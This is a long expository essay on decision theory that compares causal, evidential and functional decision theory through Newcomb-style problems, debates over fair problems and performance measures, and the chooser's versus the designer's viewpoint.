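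The case is stranger if X is CDT. If Carl knew that CDT ruled out the opaque box, he would know that it held $2,000, and CDT would advise him to take it. If he knew that CDT permitted the opaque box, he would know that it was empty, and CDT would advise against it. Like the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, Carl has reasons that change as soon as he makes up his mind. A causal theorist might therefore challenge the assumption that a theory must always permit something. Skalse notes that Jeffrey's ratificationism already permits nothing in some problems. But this would be an awkward defence of CDT, since Carl still has to take one of the boxes or go without.

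By the usual tests, Skalse's problem looks fair. An agent can win by taking the right box, and her payoff depends only on which box she takes. Whoever fills the boxes doesn't need to know which theory she follows. The rule mentions X, but it applies to everyone, so it doesn't refer to the agent's own theory. The problem doesn't require a predictor either, because someone only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if people can use X at all.

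Lewis's reply on behalf of two-boxers fails here too. Every agent faces the same two boxes with the same contents, and taking a given box would have the same effect for all of them. Followers of X and Y therefore have equal opportunities in the causal sense Wells meant.

Requiring that the rules of a fair problem never mention a decision theory doesn't seem enough to exclude the case. The person filling the boxes could describe a computer program line by line without naming the theory it follows, and Fiona might recognise that the program reasons exactly as she does. To exclude this version too, we would need to know when two algorithms count as the same, which FDT's defenders haven't settled.

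### When two people face the same problem

A defender of X could deny that followers of X and Y face the same problem, instead of calling the case unfair. Skalse distinguishes several things "the same problem" might mean. Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and acts, each act has the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

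In his own case, followers of X and Y are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, their epistemic situations differ. Fiona thinks the opaque box must be empty if she takes it, whereas Carl thinks it holds $2,000 whatever he does. If people face the same problem only when their probabilities match, the case doesn't show that one theory does better than another at the same problem.

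This defence also affects Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows she follows EDT can predict that she will one-box and infer that the opaque box is probably full, while an agent who knows he follows CDT can predict that he will two-box and infer that it is probably empty. They have different credences before they choose, so by the epistemic standard they aren't facing the same problem. They could be if neither could predict their own choice. The table below extends Skalse's definitions to the transparent-box version and assumes that all the agents know their own theories.

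| Same problem for followers of rival theories? | Skalse's boxes | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experientially | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Epistemically | No | No | No |

The entries in the physical row follow Skalse's wording, which concerns what each act would do in each possible state. A causal theorist will say that the actual state should also be the same for both agents. Under that standard, one-boxers and two-boxers face different problems in both versions of Newcomb's case, but agents choosing between Skalse's boxes still face the same problem.

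So none of these standards gives one-boxers everything they might want. The physical and experiential standards allow them to compare wealth in Newcomb's problem, but also allow the comparison that counts against FDT. The epistemic standard rules out both comparisons. Weatherson made a similar complaint about Ahmed's reply to Wells, which depended on Eva and Casey knowing what they would do later.

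Skalse also considers the answer that X gives the right advice even though followers of Y earn more. The rule and X's verdict together logically determine what is in the opaque box, so a follower of X can't claim to have lacked information, unlike someone who sensibly turns down a lottery ticket that happens to win. But Fiona can say that if FDT had recommended the opaque box, its followers would have got nothing instead of $1,000.

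That is a good reason for FDT to recommend the transparent box. But it makes Carl's case odd, because he surely isn't making a mistake when he takes the $2,000. If both of them choose correctly, then what is rational in a situation depends on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that they face different problems after all.

### The hope for a theory that never loses

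Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can beat all others in every setting. They hope that some theory, perhaps FDT, matches or beats all its rivals on every fair problem, if someone can find a satisfactory definition of fairness. In 2017 they reported that they had been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. Skalse's boxes are a good candidate for such a problem.

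With the repair from their footnote, this problem would no longer count against FDT. We would compare how Fiona and Carl each do in the problem built around their own theory, rather than how both do when X is FDT. Nobody can get more than $1,000 by following X in the problem built around X, because the $2,000 is there only when X forbids taking it. Fiona gets the full $1,000, so no rival does better.

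But if Fiona can ask for a different comparison, so can a two-boxer. He could say that the prediction in Newcomb's problem puts him at a disadvantage, and that we should compare him with one-boxers who found the same amount in the opaque box, which would put him $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that he could have had the million by predictably taking one box, whereas nothing Fiona does can make her differ from her copy.

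That answer relies on FDT's account of what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. A causal theorist holds the copy's act fixed, so he says Fiona could have won by doing something else. He also holds the contents of the box fixed, so he says the two-boxer could not have had the million. Causal theorists and defenders of FDT therefore disagree about which player had a chance to win, and so about which game is unfair.

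Soares and Fallenstein describe another case that may count against theories like FDT, a game they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. A person and a computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program follows updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and can simulate the person completely. The person has heard that the program is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9, expecting it to predict his choice. It does, and writes 1, so it gets $1. A simpler program that always wrote 5 would have earned $5 against an opponent who knew it would do so.

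If the person is responding to how the program would answer a 9, the game is fair in the sense that allows for policies, and the more sophisticated program has lost. Its defenders could say it should have had a policy of refusing to give way. But if he would have written 9 whatever the program's policy, because of what he had heard about its theory, refusing would only have cost the program its dollar. The program would then be losing money because of its theory's reputation, and Greene's condition might exclude the case.

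Critics can reasonably suspect that each side will define fairness to suit its own theory. An evidentialist could insist on comparing only people who have the same information when they choose, and EDT can't lose that comparison if credences are accurate. A causal theorist could insist that the contents of the boxes be the same for everyone, which removes Newcomb's problem from the test. CDT still wouldn't have a perfect record, because Skalse's boxes meet that requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness so that payoffs can depend on what an agent would do, and an agent who follows FDT chooses with such payoffs in mind.

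Their definition doesn't mention any decision theory, however, and they can defend it without assuming that FDT is correct. People often decide how to treat someone by predicting what she will do, as Gauthier's neighbour does before he helps with the harvest, and it is reasonable to want a decision theory that copes with this. Hardly anyone fills boxes by looking up what a decision theory permits. We can therefore expect to meet Newcomb's problem more often than Skalse's, which is a reason to care more about it, but a rare problem can still be fair.

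## Whether performance can be measured without assuming a theory

Even if everyone agreed on which decision problems are fair, they would still need a performance measure, a rule that scores decision theories by the outcomes their followers obtain. If a follower of CDT leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000, we can't tell whether her theory was a bad one to follow until we know what she would have got by following another. CDT, EDT and FDT imply different answers to that question. The circularity objection is that any measure that relies on one of these answers seems to assume one of the theories being tested.

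### Two ways to score the same games

Imagine the records of 100 games of Newcomb's problem, in which 50 players took one box and 50 took both. The predictor was right about 45 people in each group, so 45 one-boxers and 5 two-boxers had a million dollars in the opaque box. We can compare the two choices in at least two ways:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average among the players who made that choice | $900,000 | $101,000 |
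| Average if all 100 had made that choice, with the boxes left as they were | $500,000 | $501,000 |

One-boxing wins by $799,000 in the first row and loses by $1,000 in the second, although nobody disputes the records. The rows differ because the first uses EDT's way of supposing that someone acts differently and the second uses CDT's. A defender of FDT would suppose that the players' decision functions had returned different outputs and that the forecasts had changed to match, which gives the same figures as the first row. In the smoking lesion problem, though, FDT's comparison gives the same result as CDT's.

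In a post called *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld writes that there is "no agreed-upon metric to compare decision theories", even on a single problem. He suspects that finding one is "decision theory-complete", meaning that settling on a metric would be about as hard as settling on a theory, and that it would be fairly easy to work out which theory goes with which metric.

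Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had the agent behaved differently, causal theorists will say that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can find a reading on which FDT's followers do better in many problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT".

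*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* defends FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically. Two followers of FDT stay silent and serve one year each, while two followers of CDT confess and serve five each. It treats the utilities as a clear enough measure of performance, and a reader quoted Oesterheld's post in reply. The utilities don't determine which outcomes to compare. We can compare both twins staying silent with both confessing, or we can hold one twin's choice fixed and ask what the other should do. Confessing is better in the second comparison, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

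The same defender thinks that a test with 1,000 real people could demonstrate EDT's failure in a game called XOR blackmail. The game works like the message to the stock-trading program, with termites in place of the scandal. A predictor sends letters demanding money only to homeowners who have no termites and would pay, or who have termites and would refuse. In the proposed test, 500 people have termites and 500 don't. If termites cost $1,000,000, the predictor demands $1,000, and half the people in each group would pay, then the people who would pay lose $500,500 each on average, and the people who would refuse lose $500,000.

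An evidentialist would look only at the people who received a letter. Among them, the 250 who paid have no termites and lost $1,000 each, while the 250 who refused have termites and lost $1,000,000 each. She would say this is the right comparison because everyone holding a letter has the same information. The test would confirm both sets of figures but would not show which to use.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that we can leave the word "better" vague only while the choices in our examples resemble ordinary ones. It compares Newcomb's problem to a question about whether to float or fall, since no one can ordinarily choose to float. On this view, assuming that someone can predict the choice makes it so unlike an ordinary one that we have to define "better" before we can say which theory does better.

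### Experiments on acts and on theories

Greene proposes that decision theorists test theories much as medical researchers test treatments. He takes the idea partly from Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. According to Greene, under standard game theory the players should pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice a large majority of people say heads, so they win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it. Greene likewise wants to find out which theories get good results before looking for the principles behind them.

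His experiments are imaginary because decision theorists want to know what would happen in possible situations as well as actual ones. He first describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the case needs. He then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and works out the average results for different choices or different choosers. The second step is necessary because Nozick originally specified only that the player has enormous confidence in the predictor. She could be wrong, so we can't infer anyone's winnings from her confidence alone. To conclude that one-boxers get rich, we have to add that the chance of a correct forecast is as high as she thinks.

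*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* shows that if we allow deception, the theory that earns more can depend on the deceiver's rule. A being could simulate the player, let the simulation believe that it faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, and put a million dollars in the real player's box if the simulation takes both boxes. The real player knows the rule and takes both boxes. A follower of FDT then gets $1,000 and a follower of CDT gets $1,001,000. If the being instead rewards one-boxing by the simulation, the follower of FDT gets $1,001,000 and the follower of CDT gets $1,000. The real player's beliefs may be accurate in both games, so to exclude these games Greene would have to require that simulated copies have accurate beliefs too.

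Greene also has to decide what to vary and what to hold fixed. If he varies the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, everyone gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether or not they can see inside. If he instead holds fixed only the things that the act is no evidence about, he has to let the forecast vary when people can't see inside, and one-boxers do better on average. When people can see inside, taking both boxes still does better.

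If he varies the agent's decision theory, that can change what is in the box, because an accurate predictor will expect people who follow different theories to act differently. A theory that recommends one-boxing then gets better results in both versions.

In Greene's version of the smoking lesion, Susan believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition that causes cancer. Greene therefore imagines that the same share of people have the condition whichever act or theory he assigns to them. Refraining from smoking, or following a theory that recommends refraining, saves nobody from cancer and deprives everyone of the pleasure of smoking. Greene thinks this explains better than an appeal to intuition why Susan should smoke. The experiment that tracks evidence may imply that she should refrain, which he regards as one of its main difficulties.

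| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| The act | Whatever the act is no evidence about | Take one | Take both | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The theory | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | Take one | Take one | Smoke |

This table is much as we would expect from Oesterheld. The first row matches CDT, the second matches EDT, and the third matches FDT on these three cases. Greene doesn't claim that experimenting settles which row to use, and he presents his approach as compatible with the general aims of both CDT and EDT.

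Greene has a separate argument for varying theories. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep an agent from her goals, but he finds it odd to think that her rationality could be another hindrance. He suggests that if we remove differences in beliefs, abilities and luck, the people who tend to do best are the most rational. A two-boxer can accept this and still object, as Wells would, that Greene should have removed differences in opportunity too. Greene can't answer that objection just by reporting the averages again.

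Varying theories does give clear results in some cases where varying acts doesn't. When the man in the desert is choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, his estimate of what each act would cause shifts as he makes up his mind, so it's hard to say which beliefs the experiment should make accurate. If we vary theories, nearly everyone dies whichever theory they follow. But if one city is more pleasant, a theory that sends people there gives them a better last day.

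In Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus, the man can pay $1 to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict the coin. Half the people who pay survive, while nearly everyone else dies, so Greene wants a theory that recommends paying. He is less sure that an experiment on acts supports paying, because going to Damascus after tossing the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without tossing it, apart from the lost dollar.

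### Imposing a theory on a population

Decision theorists often announce that a theory gets Newcomb's problem right without explaining what they are measuring, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains. He proposes to take the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could make everyone in a population follow a theory *d*, perhaps through education or regulation. The measure is

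E(U(*d*))

which is the average utility that people would have if *d* were everyone's decision theory.

To calculate it, Sjölander uses structural equation models, a standard tool in the statistics of cause and effect. Each variable's equation gives its value from its causes and a random term. For example, whether someone gets cancer might depend on whether she has the lesion, whether she smokes and other factors. To find the effect of an intervention, we replace the equation for the variable we are changing with a chosen value and work out the rest. Sjölander includes a variable for each person's decision theory, so he can calculate the effect of changing it in the same way.

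Sjölander defines EDT as choosing the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the average utility among people who actually perform it. CDT chooses the act with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average if everyone performed it. In both cases the agent estimates these averages from her own model, which may be wrong. He also proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise the utility she herself would get.

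Suppose 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off not smoking, and each person's utility is 1 if she does what suits her and 0 if she doesn't. If everyone followed CDT as Sjölander defines it, everyone would smoke and the average utility would be 0.7. If everyone followed personal decision theory and knew what suited her, the average would be 1. Many philosophers would object that CDT is already personal, since the credences in Lewis's formula are about the agent's own situation. Sjölander suspects that some authors meant CDT in this way, but he found none who clearly said so.

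His results about which theory is best rest on two assumptions. The first is that people are right about the quantities their theory uses. For EDT and CDT these are population averages, but for personal decision theory they are the exact results each act would have for the person choosing. The second assumption is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform. This would be false if, for example, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

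The first assumption implies that followers of EDT all choose the same act as each other, and so do followers of CDT, because they use the same correct averages. Sjölander then adds the second assumption and proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory, including EDT, that leads everyone to perform the same act. He also proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as every other theory.

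If a theory affects utility only through people's acts, and it leads everyone to perform *a*, then imposing it produces an average utility of E(U(*a*)). CDT picks the act that maximizes this number, so EDT can at most match it. Personal decision theory does best for a similar reason, but its followers also have better information. They know exactly what each act would do for them, whereas followers of CDT and EDT may know only what it does on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people with the same information would do better by switching to Sjölander's theory.

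Sjölander admits that the first assumption has a "touch of circularity" in EDT's case. Followers of EDT have to be right about how well people who perform each act do, but who performs it depends on what the followers themselves decide. He answers that an agent's model exists before she acts and helps cause the facts that make it correct. His answer doesn't remove Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about the smoking lesion, since a population of EDT followers would contain no smokers whose outcomes could be averaged.

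In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail. Let A be 1 if the player takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. The small prize is *x* and the large one is *z*, so her winnings are

U = *x*A + *z*(1 − Y)

The predictor may rely on eye movements, body language or brain activity, and the player's decision theory may affect all of these. If so, her theory affects her winnings through the prediction as well as through her act, so the two optimality theorems no longer apply.

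Sjölander compares the theories directly instead. He keeps the first assumption and supposes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. CDT and personal decision theory recommend taking both boxes. Write *P*(CDT) and *P*(EDT) for the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing when the policy-maker imposes each theory. The average winnings are:

- imposing CDT: *x* + *z* × (1 − *P*(CDT))
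- imposing EDT: *z* × (1 − *P*(EDT))

Let Δ be *P*(CDT) − *P*(EDT), the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast. CDT's expected payoff exceeds EDT's by *x* − *z*Δ, so CDT does better when Δ is less than *x*/*z*. With the usual values of $1,000 for *x* and $1,000,000 for *z*, that threshold is 0.001.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. Suppose two predictors are both right 99% of the time today. The first relies on facts such as age and sex, which happen to correlate with people's decision theories but don't change if a policy-maker imposes a new one. Then Δ is 0, and imposing CDT leaves people $1,000 richer on average than imposing EDT. The second scans people's brains after the policy-maker has acted, and is still right 99% of the time. Then Δ is 0.98, and imposing EDT leaves people $979,000 richer on average than imposing CDT. Most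 versions of the story give only the predictor's record, so we can't tell from them which result to expect.

A theory that recommends choosing at random can sometimes beat both. Suppose it tells people to take both boxes with probability *p*, and let *q*(*p*) be the resulting chance of a two-boxing forecast. They then receive *xp* + *z*(1 − *q*(*p*)) on average. If *q* always rises with *p* at a rate below *x*/*z*, taking both boxes every time is best. If the rate is always above *x*/*z*, always taking one box is best. Otherwise the best *p* may lie in between, where the rate equals *x*/*z*. If *q*(*p*) is *p*², for example, the best *p* is 0.0005, and people average 25 cents more than by always taking one box.

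### Whether the policy-maker's measure is neutral

Sjölander insists that we judge all theories by the same measure, however their followers reason. His measure does this, but it is still causal because it concerns the effects of imposing a theory. An evidentialist could instead propose E(U | D = *d*), the average among people who already follow *d*. With the predictor who relies on age and sex, people who follow EDT are mostly rich and people who follow CDT are mostly poor, so EDT does better than CDT by this measure and worse by Sjölander's. Their disagreement would be the original argument about Newcomb's problem, applied to theories instead of acts.

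The policy-maker also changes everyone's theory at once. If he imposes EDT on both twins in the prisoner's dilemma, each serves one year, and if he imposes CDT, each serves five. A causal theorist will say that this doesn't show what a prisoner should do when she can decide only for herself. Sjölander's model doesn't cover the case, because he assumes that people act independently and leaves interactions to later research.

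Greene and Sjölander both score theories by average results, which is another choice. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates the question of how to score a gamble from that of what an act would lead to, and notes that most people answer the first with expected utility, often without saying so. Scoring by averages doesn't favour any of the three main theories, because they all maximise expected utility, but it would count against a theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

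A causal theorist can accept Sjölander's figures and still take both boxes. She can agree that a policy-maker who expects brain scans should promote EDT, just as she grants that someone could benefit from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. The measure is useful for calculating how much a policy would gain, but choosing which theory to promote is a different problem from choosing how many boxes to take.

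### What "winning" could mean

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend the objection to rules of reasoning in general. They respond to a claim they had often heard, that we can choose between decision theories by seeing which one gets the most utility. They consider four things "winning" could mean and argue that each gives very little guidance unless we add principles that don't rest on performance.

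Good performance could mean avoiding dominated strategies, in the broad sense of plans that the agent is certain are worse for her than something else she could do. Dutch book arguments rely on this idea. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that these arguments show only that an agent who avoids sure losses acts as if she had some credences and utilities and maximised expected utility. The arguments don't show which credences she should have, or that she should decide by calculating expected utility. She could have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability distributions, and still avoid sure losses by choosing among the plans that a suitable rule permits.

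In the dispute between CDT and its rivals, the principle of avoiding sure losses rules out some choices, such as paying 20 cents on Monday to cancel the sale, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer does. But she could avoid that loss by sticking to a plan, by using several sets of credences or by following EDT, and the principle doesn't determine which she should do. Some philosophers would deny that she has done anything wrong. Hedden argued in a 2015 paper that a person at two different times is in effect two decision-makers, and on that view Monday's buyer has no duty to coordinate with Tuesday's.

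"Winning" could also mean doing well in the long run. Some methods for choosing repeatedly under uncertainty have been proven to approach the best possible results, given enough attempts. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that these proofs assume we can always try again after a mistake, whereas some mistakes are permanent. The proofs also assume that we can observe how well we have done, but people who care about the whole future can observe only rough signs of that.

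Past success is a reason to trust a way of making decisions only if whatever produced that success is still at work. Going with one's gut may work well for judging people but badly for picking stocks, and we need some idea of how each works to know that. If we justified that idea by its past success too, we would face the same question again. Past success also favors one of the theories being compared. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that an agent who learns from past success in this way ends up choosing as EDT recommends, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept past success as a neutral test.

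Finally, people sometimes say a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right. Someone may feel, for instance, that refusing the stock-trading researcher's demand is the winning choice and count that in CDT's favour. Clifton and DiGiovanni think this is a strange standard for anyone who thinks we should judge acts by their consequences, because it means judging a theory by whether we like its advice.

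They conclude that we also need principles we accept because "our philosophical conscience can't deny them", such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. They compare choosing these principles to choosing ethical ones, which people can discuss and revise even if there is no fact about which are correct. Where their principles don't settle what to believe or do, they prefer to suspend judgment.

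Some readers objected that nobody holds the view being criticized. One said he knew of no one who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell us what to do. The reply was that arguments from dominance and sure loss are very common, and that people often appeal to performance in conversation without noticing how much they have assumed. Both sides can be right, because hardly anyone would defend the claim once it was spelled out, but "FDT wins" still sounds like a factual result when it depends on a disputed way of measuring performance.

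Someone with imprecise credences who makes a new plan at every step may suffer a sure loss unless she also rules out plans that look dominated from some fixed earlier point of view. So avoiding sure losses, the first kind of winning, requires more than choosing any plan that seems permissible at the moment, although it still leaves her credences largely unconstrained.

A third objection was about Newcomb's problem. The reader thought that "winning" is a good way to see what is wrong with two-boxing, because it makes us notice which possibilities are real. An agent's choice can affect whether she ever faces it, and an ordinary payoff table leaves this out. If the predictor is perfect, for example, nobody will ever take both boxes and find a million dollars, so we shouldn't count that outcome as achievable. A causal theorist agrees that it will never happen but still thinks that every one-boxer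 would have got an extra thousand dollars by taking both boxes, and counting winnings can't show that she is wrong.

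## The chooser's viewpoint and the designer's viewpoint

An engineer who builds a player for the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem decides, before the predictor examines the player, how she will choose. The player decides later, when she can see the money. Both can want her to get as much money as possible and agree about how the predictor works. They will still disagree about whether she should leave the $1,000 behind, because the engineer is asking what kind of player to build, while she is asking what to do now, given what she knows.

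Suppose that 100 players would leave the thousand on seeing two full boxes, that another 100 would take both, and that everyone would take both if the big box were empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, we can expect this:

| | See two full boxes | See an empty big box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave the thousand | 99 players get $1,000,000 | 1 player gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
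| Would take both | 1 player gets $1,001,000 | 99 players get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The engineer compares the averages in the last column and builds an agent who leaves the $1,000. A player who sees two full boxes is already in the first column, where taking both pays $1,000 more. Agents who leave the $1,000 average more only because they usually find the big box full.

### Advice for someone who can see the money

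Schwarz thinks decision theory should advise the chooser. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he argues that followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT when both face the same situation, and that followers of FDT do better only if we also count their tendency to get into better situations. He accepts that a designer should count this tendency, but he doesn't think it makes FDT's advice to the chooser good.

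Schwarz gives the example of a man whose indiscretion will ruin him if it becomes public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, offers to keep quiet for $1. The man is certain that he will never face anything similar again, so he would gain nothing from a reputation for refusing. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay. Under FDT he should refuse, because blackmailers rarely bother people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the man *is* being blackmailed, and that avoiding it is "not something you can choose". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes the related complaint that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

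FDT gives this advice only if the blackmailer is very accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case in which exposure would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. She makes the threat only if she expects him to pay. If she is wrong about 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so he should refuse. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so he should pay. If the demand is only $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, he should refuse only if her error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate, and FDT then still implies that a man who receives the threat should ruin himself to save $1.

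Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. But he would instead build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, a twin who confesses alone goes free while the other serves ten years. If each twin minds the other's years in prison as much as her own, she wants the smallest total. The total is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so silence is never worse than confessing and is sometimes better. CDT also gives a man a reason to refuse blackmail if he is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

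One reader objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. The objection is reasonable if we want to know which theory best serves a given set of goals, since an engineer who can choose an agent's goals could make almost any theory look good. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises.

Schwarz has another reason to doubt that an engineer would choose FDT. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So Schwarz argues that under FDT the man should have children. An engineer designing only the son wouldn't want him to, because nothing about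 the son's design affects what his father did. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if the theory gave different advice to everyone who uses it, which is a bigger change than an engineer can make to one agent.

Readers replied that either the father's choice wasn't the same, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way, or the puzzle goes back through every earlier generation. Schwarz answered that the son only needs some reason to believe that the choices were the same. FDT doesn't yet have an agreed account of when two decisions depend on the same function, so it is hard to say who is right.

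### Choosing as one would have wished to be built

Yudkowsky and Soares think the player should take the engineer's conclusion as advice to herself. Followers of CDT and EDT would both commit to leaving the thousand if they knew about the transparent boxes in advance. If it is rational to make that commitment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had made it. Real commitments take foresight and sometimes money, and an agent who simply chooses as if committed needs neither. They add that everyone should be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, whatever theory they hold themselves. It would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children to keep them from learning the correct theory and doing worse.

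In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that someone who knows she will face the problem should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. But he thinks that binding turns her future self into an automaton, who takes one box without *deciding* to because she is only carrying out a plan. On his view, a rational agent can end up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to. An unbound player still has a decision to make, and the argument from commitment doesn't show that she should make it as if she were bound. Gauthier's argument had a similar gap between showing that a disposition is rational and showing that the act it produces is rational.

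Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap with FDT's way of imagining alternatives. When a follower of FDT considers taking two full boxes, she mostly imagines finding the big one empty. Schwarz objects that FDT judges an act by situations in which nobody performs it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also requires imagining impossible things. If the world is deterministic, only one act is compatible with the past and the laws of nature, yet a follower of CDT imagines doing several.

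That reply works against the objection that FDT is incoherent because a function can have only one output, but it is weaker against the player's complaint. When she imagines taking both boxes under CDT, what she imagines may conflict with facts about her brain that she doesn't know, whereas under FDT she has to set aside the million dollars she can see.

Some defenders of FDT try to show that the engineer's concerns matter from the player's own viewpoint. If the predictor works by simulating the player, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose she cares only about how much the real player gets. Leaving the thousand causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if she is real. So even under CDT, she should leave the thousand if her credence that she is the simulation is above about 0.001. When a reader made a similar point about the blackmail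 case, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. The argument also fails if the predictor uses something other than a simulation, or if a simulated player would care only about herself.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives up the claim that leaving the thousand is the rational choice. It proposes making a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment will act as FDT recommends, for a reason like loyalty to her past self. Whether people could keep it when their lives were at stake is left as an empirical question. This version avoids Schwarz's objection, but it gives a player who never made the commitment no reason to leave the thousand.

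Others would rule out the engineer's question. A passage in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* states the view that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. The reply there is that you are welcome "to define your way to victory". Defining the two questions as separate doesn't show that the answer to one is irrelevant to the other.

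### How a theory can recommend itself

Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so we can apply a theory to the question of whether to adopt it. Brian Skyrms raised this possibility in 1982, and Meacham made it precise. He starts with an agent's credences and utilities at some time, which he calls a perspective. We then take three steps:

1. Work out how someone who followed the theory would act in every decision problem she might face. This gives one or more comprehensive strategies.
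2. Use the theory to rank all comprehensive strategies from the chosen perspective.
3. See whether the strategies from the first step are among the best in the second. If so, the theory is self-recommending from that perspective.

CDT fails this test if we apply it the day before the predictor examines a player for the transparent-box game. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever she sees. But the player's strategy will influence the prediction, so when we compare the strategies by their effects, CDT ranks leaving the thousand when both boxes are full above its own strategy. Meacham points out that EDT also fails the test in this game.

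CDT can also fail when nobody is predicting anything. Meacham's example is Satan's apple, where CDT leads Eve to accept every piece, even though it ranks the strategy of taking only the first hundred above taking them all. A causal theorist can't blame this result on someone who rewards irrationality, because Eve's loss comes only from the pieces she takes.

### The successor that CDT would choose

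If a follower of CDT could rewrite her own way of choosing, she would not replace it with FDT. Suppose she gets the chance on Monday. One predictor examined her on Sunday, and another will examine her on Tuesday. On Friday, each will offer her the usual two boxes, with the big one closed. Both predictors are right 99% of the time.

What she does on Monday can affect Tuesday's prediction. If she becomes someone who will take one box from that predictor, she can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. She can't affect Sunday's prediction, so taking both boxes from that predictor gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever that one contains. She should therefore become someone who takes one box from the Tuesday predictor and both from the Sunday predictor, even though the boxes and the predictors' accuracy are the same.

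Soares and Fallenstein describe the general rule that, at time *t*, a follower of CDT should become an agent who will always do what would have been best given the causal facts at *t*. The new agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began earlier.

CDT's advice to an agent can change even when the agent's goals don't, as in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, CDT advises the agent to turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent can only make the change after the copying, CDT advises against it, because the change would no longer affect the copy's decision.

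The timing can be costly for a computer program, because other people may have old copies of it. In another of their cases, a researcher has a trading program's original code and can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The program can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides, and he allows for this when predicting whether it will pay. If the original code would lead the program to rewrite itself to refuse payment, he won't release the virus.

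A program that follows CDT won't do this. It reasons that the researcher is studying a separate copy, whose behaviour it can no longer affect. If that copy leads him to expect payment, the virus is coming anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the program might even pay $49 million to stop someone from giving it the power to refuse, since its total loss would be $149 million, which is still less than $150 million.

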